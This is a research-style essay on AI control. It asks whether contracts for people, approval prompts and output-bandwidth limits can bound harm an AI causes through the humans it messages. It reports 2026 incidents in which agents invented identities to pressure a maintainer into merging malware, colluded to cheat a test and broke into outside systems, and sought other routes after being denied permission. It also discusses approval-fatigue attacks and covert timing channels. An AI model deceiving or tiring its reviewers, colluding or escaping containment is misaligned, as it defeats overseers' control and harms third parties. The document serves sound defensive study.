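Moon and Varshney distinguish three kinds of guarantee about AI systems. An empirical guarantee covers tested inputs, a distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every input. Their proof about actions is universal, whereas a clerk's average error rate is distributional. They leave formally combining their proof with statistical guarantees about the content a model produces to future work. Such a combination could help bound how often an agent writes false messages under specified conditions, but the company would still need to know how the clerk responds to them.

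### The AI chooses what the clerk reads

The main objection to contracts for people generalises this problem:

1. The evidence for a contract comes from how people have responded to messages they have already received.
2. The AI can choose any sequence of messages that the mediator permits.
3. Some permitted sequence would make the clerk break her contract, or would cause harm while she keeps it.
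4. A capable AI can find such a sequence.

If these premises are true, the clerk's good record is a poor reason to believe that she will keep the contract or that keeping it will be enough.

The objection doesn't show that assume-guarantee claims are incoherent. "If the clerk keeps the contract, no payment goes to an unconfirmed account" can be true even if she breaks the contract every Friday, though the company then learns nothing from it about Fridays. To say the system is safe, the company also needs a good reason to think she will keep the contract.

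The evidence for a guarantee is weakest when a company relies on a clerk's past behaviour. She may have made every required telephone call for ten years without ever receiving a message that a skilled manipulator wrote specifically for her. Her record matters much less if the banking system refuses to change an account until the supplier confirms it, because a machine then enforces the rule.

Whether a harmful sequence of messages exists is partly an empirical question, which experiments on persuasion and approval can help answer. It would be surprising if no such sequence existed, since human fraudsters already persuade experienced employees to skip security checks. The AI may also be able to cause harm by exploiting a gap in the procedure, without manipulating anyone into breaking a rule, as the example of the changed telephone number shows.

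A single harmful sequence disproves an unconditional guarantee, even if the AI couldn't find it by searching and would produce it only by accident. The AI's ability to search for such a sequence matters when the company makes a claim about probability.

This search may not be easy. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of a program, but the AI can't make an exact copy of the clerk, and a failed attempt may make her suspicious. But an AI that writes to clerks at thousands of companies gets many attempts, and what works on one may work on others. It can also learn about common accounting procedures without contacting anyone.

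Moon and Varshney argue that the match between their formal model and the deployed software does not weaken as AI systems become more capable. A contract for a person lacks this advantage. The clerk might keep it with one model and break it when the company installs a more persuasive one, even though her training and instructions are the same. The assume-guarantee claim then depends indirectly on the AI's capabilities, and one of the main reasons for proving something about the software was to remove that dependence.

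### Narrower tasks, smaller powers and tests

One reply to the objection is to give the clerk less to judge. If she is told to call the supplier whenever a request looks suspicious, the AI can try to make its request look normal. The wording of the request should matter less if she must call before every change of account. Basin and colleagues likewise prefer rules that apply at every step of a protocol, because such rules make simpler guidelines.

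The AI could still argue for an exception, perhaps by telling the clerk that the supplier's telephones are down and that a factory will stop at noon if she doesn't pay. The company can rule out exceptions by requiring the supplier to confirm the account directly with the bank before the system accepts it. The proof then relies on the confirmation mechanism and the supplier's staff rather than on the clerk's willingness to make a call. But if that mechanism breaks down, a genuine supplier may have to wait for its money, and the clerk can't use her judgement to help.

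A second reply is to limit her powers as well as giving her a contract. The contract requires her to pay only confirmed accounts, and if she breaks it, the bank still limits the loss to £20,000 a day. This seems much better than the contract alone, because one mistake no longer removes all protection. Somebody at the company or the bank can still raise the limit, so the company needs a contract for that person too. That contract may be easier to defend, since he has fewer reasons to read the agent's messages and the company could forbid him to act on them.

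The company could also test whether the clerk keeps to the contract by sending her deceptive messages and counting how often she skips the telephone call. If each test independently has the same probability of failure, and she passes all $N$ tests, the company can be 95% confident that this probability is below roughly $3/N$. To be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

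One clerk would probably notice that many fake emails. Testing many clerks a few times each would be more practical, but it would estimate an average across clerks, and an AI might look for the most gullible one. The result would also apply only to the kinds of messages in the tests. Using a capable AI to write the messages would make the tests more realistic, but the company would have to repeat the tests whenever it installed a more capable model, although it could keep the proof about its software.

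Experience with other critical systems suggests that checking these assumptions deserves at least as much effort as the proof. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, which checks that a system meets its safety requirements. They report that investigators have traced all the failures to requirements validation, which checks whether those requirements deal with the actual hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal with the consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

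The changed telephone number is a similar failure. The clerk met every requirement in her contract, but nobody had considered how a false number might get into the file. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that guidance on human factors usually concerns trained operators, while many systems must deal with the public. The purchasing company can train its clerk, but her contract also depends on whoever answers the telephone at each of the twelve suppliers.

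## How reliably do people behave when an AI tries to influence them?

The company needs a good reason to think the clerk will keep her contract when the AI chooses what she reads. For years, the best-known evidence came from a game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, played the part of a superintelligent AI that could communicate only by text chat. Another person played the gatekeeper, who could release the AI and had said beforehand that no argument would persuade him to. They had to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky reported that his first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes and won one.

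Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so other people can't tell whether his argument would work on a real guard or worked only because there was no real AI in the box. Five games against volunteers also can't give a failure rate. But they suggest that some people who say nothing could persuade them are wrong, so the company shouldn't rely on the clerk's own confidence. Researchers have since run controlled experiments with thousands of people.

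### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Their four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, the AI persuaders moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any human group did.

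| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies themselves. They had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points, and the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

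The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the experimenters held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 without the limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

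The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

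Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis that found earlier AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people.

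*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller study that came closer to fraud. It investigated scams in which criminals spend weeks building an emotional relationship before asking for money. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. Participants trusted the model more than the human operators (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the humans. These percentages are very uncertain, because the gap between them amounts to no more than about six people.

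### Would a trained clerk break a procedure?

None of these experiments tested whether an AI can make trained staff break a rule. The participants in the donation experiment had no employer telling them to keep the pound, and they had almost nothing to lose from a wrong decision. The clerk has instructions to telephone the supplier, and she may lose her job if she ignores them. She can also make the call without first winning an argument with the AI about whether the account is genuine. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale therefore can't be converted into a probability that she skips the call.

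The experiments may also understate the danger in some ways. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, whereas the clerk may have received a year of accurate messages from the purchasing agent before the false one. The effects faded, but participants who had given to charity didn't get their money back. The AI would likewise need to persuade the clerk only for the minutes it takes to make a payment, so the fading does little to protect the company.

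The result about false claims is more directly useful, as it supports requiring the clerk to call before every change of account. She may be no better than these participants at noticing false claims.

Tests of workplace phishing come closer to measuring whether people follow procedures. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a link or giving away a password, and many employers send harmless imitations to see who falls for them. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a year of these tests at one organisation, which gave employees immediate feedback. The success rate of the test emails fell from 8.5% in January to a low of 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. At least 35.5% of employees fell for one at some point. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

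Other trials found less benefit from training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. The employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months, and those who had recently completed their annual security training were not significantly less likely to fail the simulations. According to SC Magazine UK's news report on the trial, *Research*, 56% of employees clicked at least one malicious link. In an earlier workplace experiment, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), one group of employees could read a training page after failing a test. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without training.

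These figures make the company's earlier bound of 20% a year look optimistic, because it took $\varepsilon$, the clerk's chance of a breach per message, to be one in a thousand. With 4.2% instead, 200 messages would give

$$n\varepsilon = 200 \times 0.042 = 8.4,$$

which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed one. If the person answering the telephone at each of the twelve suppliers also had an independent 4.2% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one would be is

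$$1 - (1 - 0.042)^{12} \approx 40\%.$$

Clicking a link is a much easier mistake to make than changing a supplier's account without a telephone call, so the clerk may do far better than 4.2%. But these trials used prepared emails sent to large numbers of employees, while an AI could write for her in particular and adjust to her replies. The phishing results show that ordinary training leaves failure rates well above those a company would want to put in a guarantee, but they don't provide a value for $\varepsilon$.

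### Approving what an agent does

Many companies already rely on the user to read each action an agent proposes and refuse the bad ones. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 systems asked people to approve actions while the agent was running. None used what they call intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request.

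Wang and colleagues conclude that agent security is fundamentally a problem of how agents and people interact. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify everything the user would accept, and a better model can't supply information the user never gave. A second model that judges the first one's actions may fall for the same planted instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore think people have to stay involved, but they also say approval prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". They found no existing mechanism that combines strong security with little effort for the user.

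This problem is usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands in those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

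Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

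Anthropic published this study to support its decision to let the classifier replace most of the prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and might have taken more care with their own files. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and nobody tried to talk them into approving anything. If a colleague countersigned the clerk's payments with no more care than these testers took, he would stop roughly one bad payment in seven. The company's human safeguards could therefore be weak even if its AI never learned to manipulate anyone.

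Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better results among people with no software background. Her 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. Those who saw only the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven, blocked 53.9%.

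A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about, and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. Some approvals may have been sensible. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

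Yan's participants read 18 descriptions in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers saw technical commands in sessions that could include dozens of prompts. This may explain much of the difference between 59.6% and 13.6%, although the studies also used different tasks and kinds of bad action. Claude Code's users likewise reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they want something else done, not because they have spotted a danger, but they do seem to read the plans.

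Records of real failures show the same weaknesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. These were all reports of failures, so they can't show how often review works.

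Refusing an action once may not prevent it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for another way to proceed when someone denies them permission. If a reviewer stops 60% of harmful requests and judges each one independently, she will stop all five of an agent's attempts only $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of the time. A real reviewer might do better if the first attempt makes her suspicious, or worse if she gets tired.

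An attacker could also try to tire the clerk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. The purchasing agent could do something similar using only permitted messages, by sending the clerk fifty genuine changes of address before one false change of account.

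### The maintainer who refused the code

In July 2026, AI agents tried to manipulate real people during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

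In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. An outsider had also warned publicly that the code was malware, according to a blog post that quotes AISI's technical report (Willison, 2026). The agent denied this and used a second account to post a supposedly independent endorsement.

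AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The outsider had tested the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

The maintainer did what a contract for his role would have required, even though a capable model deliberately tried to deceive him. This is better evidence than an opinion survey, but it is only one case. One success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 95%, by the same calculation that gave the figure of about 3,000 successful tests for the clerk. Maintainers of public projects also expect strangers to send them bad code, while the clerk has less reason to distrust a message from her own company's system.

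The agent's behaviour may not generalise either. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without that fault. AISI isn't sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so.

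No agent broke out of its sandbox in these runs, so a guarantee that the agents couldn't escape from the test machines into AISI's other systems would have held throughout, even while one of them was inventing people to pressure a maintainer. This is like the case of the changed bank details, except that the recipient was different and the outcome was better.

A few months earlier, in February 2026, another maintainer reported that an AI agent had published an article attacking him after he rejected its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib, didn't give in. It was unclear at the time who was running the agent or how much that person had directed it, so the case is weaker evidence about what agents do unprompted. It does show that an agent can be used to pressure a recipient by threatening his reputation, as well as by telling him a false story.

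### Breaches that needed no persuasion

The largest agent incidents of 2026 mainly involved software and configuration. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, writes that about 1,200 agents had been using an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents did not have to persuade Hugging Face's staff to get in.

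In other cases the agents didn't need to break out. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares the three companies' incidents, reports that Google's Gemini reached the systems of three real organisations in a similar way. Google said the model stopped each time, though only after it had gained access.

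Effect exclusivity was false in those misconfigured tests because at least one route out was open, although the people running them thought all were closed. They made this mistake before the AI did anything, so resistance to persuasion wouldn't have helped. People at OpenAI also failed to act. Raftari recounts that monitoring detected suspicious network activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluation continued. Staff later removed a compromised system, then resumed cyber evaluations before understanding how the warning signs were connected.

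On this record, a company's operators are more likely to leave a connection open or fail to act on an alarm than to be manipulated by a brilliant AI. A company that worries only about manipulation neglects these likelier failures, which it can reduce with ordinary engineering and better procedures. But the record comes largely from cybersecurity tests, which reward agents for breaking into computers and usually give them nobody to write to. The purchasing agent, by contrast, can reach the bank only through what it writes to people, provided the engineers' proof is sound and they have configured the system correctly.

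## Does limiting output bandwidth bound what an AI can cause through people?

If the purchasing agent can reach the bank only through what it writes to people, the engineers could let it write very little. A mediator can count bits without interpreting them, so a length limit is boundary-enforceable, unlike a rule against deception. The engineers also wouldn't need to study the model. Whether the limit protects the company depends on how much harm a few bits can cause.

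Computer security has a precedent for limiting bandwidth. A covert channel is a route for information that a system's designers did not intend, such as Lampson's program that signals by varying how heavily it uses the machine. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for evaluating secure computers, classed covert channels faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It accepted channels slower than one bit per second in most settings, since closing all of them could be very expensive.

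At one bit per second, a program can still leak 28,800 bits in an eight-hour day, enough for several hundred words. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to relying on such rates. The proper measure of a channel's speed is its capacity, the highest average rate at which it can carry information in the long run. They described a channel that has zero capacity but can carry any message without error. Its first bit takes one tick, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero, but four bits get through in $1+2+4+8=15$ ticks.

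Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits a system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. A ten-bit secret might be worth protecting if it could get out in a second but not if it would take a week.

Short messages are even more of a problem when the reader acts on them. A "yes" carries only one bit, but it may be the answer to "Shall I pay this?" For an AI that writes to people, the relevant quantity is therefore its output bandwidth, meaning the total number of bits it can choose freely over the whole interaction, regardless of how slowly it sends them.

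### Replacing the AI with a coin

Suppose the mediator lets the AI choose $N$ bits in total and fixes everything else about its messages. Now imagine that someone secretly replaces the AI with a coin and tosses it for each bit. Whatever sequence the AI would have sent, the coin produces the same one with probability $2^{-N}$. When it does, the clerk reads exactly the same messages and responds in the same way. So if the AI's messages lead to harm with probability $p$, the coin's messages do so with probability at least $2^{-N}p$. If $h$ is the coin's probability of causing harm, then

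$$h \ge 2^{-N}p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le 2^{N}h.$$

The bound holds even if the AI adapts to the clerk's replies and knows things about her that her employer doesn't, because the coin's chance of matching the AI's $N$ choices doesn't depend on her replies or on what the AI knows. The bound also doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is.

If random messages lead to harm one time in a million, the bound looks like this:

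| Bits the AI chooses | Possible messages | Upper bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 52% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | no bound |

Each extra bit doubles the bound, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful. Four freely chosen letters carry almost 19 bits, and an eight-digit account number carries nearly 27. The AI in the persuasion experiments wrote 294 words per message. Even with only two options for each word, one such message would carry 294 bits. For the bound to be of any use, $h$ would then have to be less than one in $10^{88}$.

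For free text, $h$ really is tiny, because a coin almost always produces gibberish. This doesn't help. For a single message of $N$ bits,

$$2^{N}h = \sum_{m} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid m),$$

where the sum runs over every possible message. If even one message is certain to cause harm, the sum is at least one and the bound is empty. Free text includes every scam letter anyone has ever written.

The argument requires people to respond to the messages regardless of who or what chose them. If the clerk knew that coin flips were choosing her messages, she would ignore them, but the company needs the value of $h$ for a clerk who takes them seriously. If she hears that the new model is brilliant and trusts it more, $h$ may rise, and the company would have to estimate it again, though the formula would stay the same.

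Accidents that have nothing to do with the AI also count towards $h$. If the clerk sends money to the wrong account once in ten thousand cases anyway, ten bits give a bound of about 10%, not 0.1%. The engineers can subtract the probability of these accidents from $h$ before multiplying, but only if no message makes them less likely.

Finding $h$ by experiment is hard. By the rule that gave 3,000 tests for the clerk, the company would need to send about three million random messages without causing harm to be 95% confident that $h$ is below one in a million. With ten bits, it could instead send each of the 1,024 possible messages about 3,000 times and check directly that none causes harm more than one time in a thousand. That also takes about three million tests, so the coin argument doesn't reduce the testing needed. In practice, the company would have to base its case for a low $h$ on what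 the messages can contain and what the clerk can do.

Babcock and colleagues wanted such a limit for what they called heavy containment, in which an AI cannot send messages complex enough to manipulate people into breaking security. They called for research on how much information such a rule would let through. If $h$ is one in a million, the coin argument gives a limit of ten bits if the company will accept a risk of 0.1%, and fewer than five characters of text even if it will accept almost any risk.

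Engineers can prove under havoc semantics that the software never lets the AI choose more than $N$ bits. If effect exclusivity holds, this proof is an ordinary containment guarantee. Multiplying $2^N$ by an estimate of how people respond to random messages then gives a guarantee-like claim about effects the AI causes through people, but that claim is only as reliable as the estimate.

### Repeated answers, timing and silence

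Twenty yes-or-no answers carry as many bits as one twenty-bit message, so limiting the size of each message does not limit the total number of bits sent. If $h$ is one in a million for the whole exchange, the bound no longer rules anything out by the twentieth answer.

The engineers can do better if they know more about the clerk. Suppose that after any history of earlier messages, a random $k$-bit message leads to harm with probability at most $h_k$ before the next one arrives. Over $n$ messages, the chance of harm is then at most

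$$n \cdot 2^{k} h_k.$$

For twenty one-bit answers and $h_k$ of one in a million, this is 0.004%. But "any history" includes the histories the AI would choose. If nineteen correct answers make the clerk trust the twentieth completely, $h_k$ has to describe her in that state and may be much larger than one in a million.

The AI can also send bits through the timing of its output. Moskowitz and Kang distinguish storage channels, where the receiver gets different responses, from timing channels, where the response is always the same but arrives at different times. In one of their examples, a payroll program with access to secret data returns only a notice that it has finished, but it can signal by delaying that notice.

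Suppose the purchasing agent may send the clerk one of four codes each day. The choice of code alone can carry two bits. If the agent can also choose any minute of an eight-hour day to send it, there are 1,920 combinations of code and minute. Including the option of sending nothing, it has 1,921 choices, which can carry almost eleven bits. Choosing among the thirteen addresses as well adds at most 3.7 bits.

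The mediator can remove most of this freedom by sending exactly one code to the same person at nine every morning, with "nothing to report" as one of the four codes, but urgent news then has to wait until the next day. The payroll system had a similar problem. One proposed filter would close the timing channel by acknowledging each request immediately and blocking any real reply, but the sender then couldn't tell whether its request had arrived. Moskowitz and Kang argued that engineers can never completely eliminate covert channels from such systems, and warned that a designer who pursues security without regard to performance ends up with a "secure brick".

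Adding noise is a common way to weaken a covert channel, but it works badly on messages that people read. If the mediator replaces half of the agent's codes with random ones, the clerk still receives the agent's preferred code 62.5% of the time, because the random replacement sometimes matches it. Even when the agent is honest, 37.5% of the codes the clerk receives are wrong.

### A trusted writer in place of the coin

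The argument also works with a more useful source of messages than a colleague who writes at random. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer, an idea of MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to $\gamma$.

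No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. If $P$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, which cannot be negative, then

$$P(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of its base distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is at most a hundred. The bound holds even for costs that nobody thought to specify. If $\gamma$ makes all $2^N$ messages equally likely and $q$ is $2^{-N}$, the quantilizer sends the best message and the factor is $2^N$, as before.

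If a trusted person writes the messages, they can be long while the AI still has few choices. Suppose a careful employee writes eight drafts of an email to the clerk without any influence from the AI, and the AI then picks which one to send, a choice of only three bits. If each draft has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a fraudulent payment, the chance that the email sent leads to one is at most eight in 100,000, however clever the AI is. The drawback is that the employee has to write eight emails for each one the company sends.

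MIRI notes that everything depends on the choice of $\gamma$ and that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. With $q$ at one in ten, the factor is ten for one message, but it can reach ten billion for ten messages if the harm comes from how they combine. The entry *Quantilization* on the discussion site LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

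The company could draw on its email archive instead of paying someone to write drafts. But the archive contains old mistakes and perhaps some successful frauds, and the AI can choose those. If one archived message in a thousand would mislead the clerk, choosing from the top 1% raises the bound on the chance of misleading her to 10%. Most old emails also won't fit today's invoice. The company needs a distribution over what a careful employee would write in the present situation, and the usual way to get one is to train a model to imitate such an employee.

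### When the trusted writer is an imitation

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the trusted source is an imitation. Developers often train a language model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. To keep the model from drifting into strange behaviour, they penalise it for departing from the original predictor. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would expect to gain from the output that it came from the new model and not the predictor. This penalty serves a similar purpose to a bandwidth limit. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most $\log_2(1/q)$ bits.

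An agent can stay close to an imitation of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose the employee never sends unverified account numbers, but the imitation does so one time in a million because observations of her behavior don't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the employee, because it sometimes does something she never does.

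An agent with a modest divergence budget can make such behaviour much more common, and Cohen and colleagues proved that new situations give it an opportunity to do so. They considered an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computer program that might describe the employee and gives shorter programs more initial weight. For any program that fits her record, a second program can match it until some simple event first occurs, such as an invoice arriving in a new currency, and then switch to whatever behaviour best increases the agent's reward.

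The second program is $\Delta$ bits longer than the first. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so nothing in the employee's record can count against the second. The imitator must therefore assign at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of its belief to the possibility that she will suddenly start pursuing that reward. An agent with a budget of roughly $\Delta$ bits can turn this possibility into its normal behaviour. $\Delta$ is small if both the reward and the new event are simple to describe.

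More records of the employee's work don't solve the problem. They help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this improvement grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so the theorem doesn't directly describe a real language model. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent against Mixtral-8x7B, a real predictive model, and found that the agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They called the result bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledged that the experiment doesn't establish that the policies with the highest rewards are simple, which is a step in their argument.

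An earlier design avoids the problem by having the imitator ask for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the imitator's chance of handing the decision to the person. In a new situation the models disagree a lot, so the imitator usually asks for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would be unlikely with the person acting throughout, they can also bound its probability under the imitator. Its requests for help become rarer over time.

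A test of this used a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations in each, and no client left.

The proof requires the person's true behaviour to match one of the models that the imitator considers. The researchers built their simulation to meet this condition. For a purchasing agent, the set of models would have to be enormous. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the method needs approximations before anyone can test it as a base for a real agent. Someone trustworthy would also have to be available to answer the imitator's questions, and the imitator could still make the same mistakes as that person.

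### Low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles

An oracle is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that an oracle wants to escape, that at least one possible answer would get it released, and that it is intelligent enough to find that answer. They proposed two designs that would still be useful under these assumptions.

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that people have already vetted. In the simplest case, it can only answer yes or no. If no answer on the list leads to escape, the oracle can't escape, whatever its goals. This guarantee is stronger than the coin argument, which gives only a probability, but it depends on people having judged every answer correctly. Limiting the number of answers does little by itself to ensure safety, since even a choice between "pay" and "don't pay" may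 be dangerous.

Checking each answer separately doesn't make a combination of answers safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a question with 1,024 possible answers. People who trust only messages of up to five bits might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half could be harmless, but the two oracles could cooperate to produce a dangerous ten-bit message. The remedy is to check the first answer and finish rewarding the first oracle before starting the second, so people can't ask questions whose parts make sense only together. Each oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its current answer, or it might build up a dangerous message over several questions.

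Someone also has to think of the possible answers in advance, so the design suits questions such as which of fifty companies' shares will do best next week. The answer may still cause the outcome, because investors may buy the shares the oracle selects. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an unlikely result can make it likely.

The counterfactual oracle may write as much as it likes, but it gets no reward for influencing readers. Usually the system switches it off with zero reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs, in which nobody ever reads the answer and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores it. If $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity to predict and $o$ is the answer, the reward is

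$$R = I_E \, S(F,o).$$

The scoring rule $S$ gives the best expected score for reporting the expected value of $F$. The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads the answer.

The prediction can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly in cases where its prediction was erased before anyone read it. But a company it predicted would make 6 made 7.8 after the prediction became public, and the error in such cases never went away.

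A counterfactual oracle can only be asked questions that an automatic system can score without anyone reading the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test the treatment during an erasure. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question if the first answer is erased, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so users wouldn't lose real answers.

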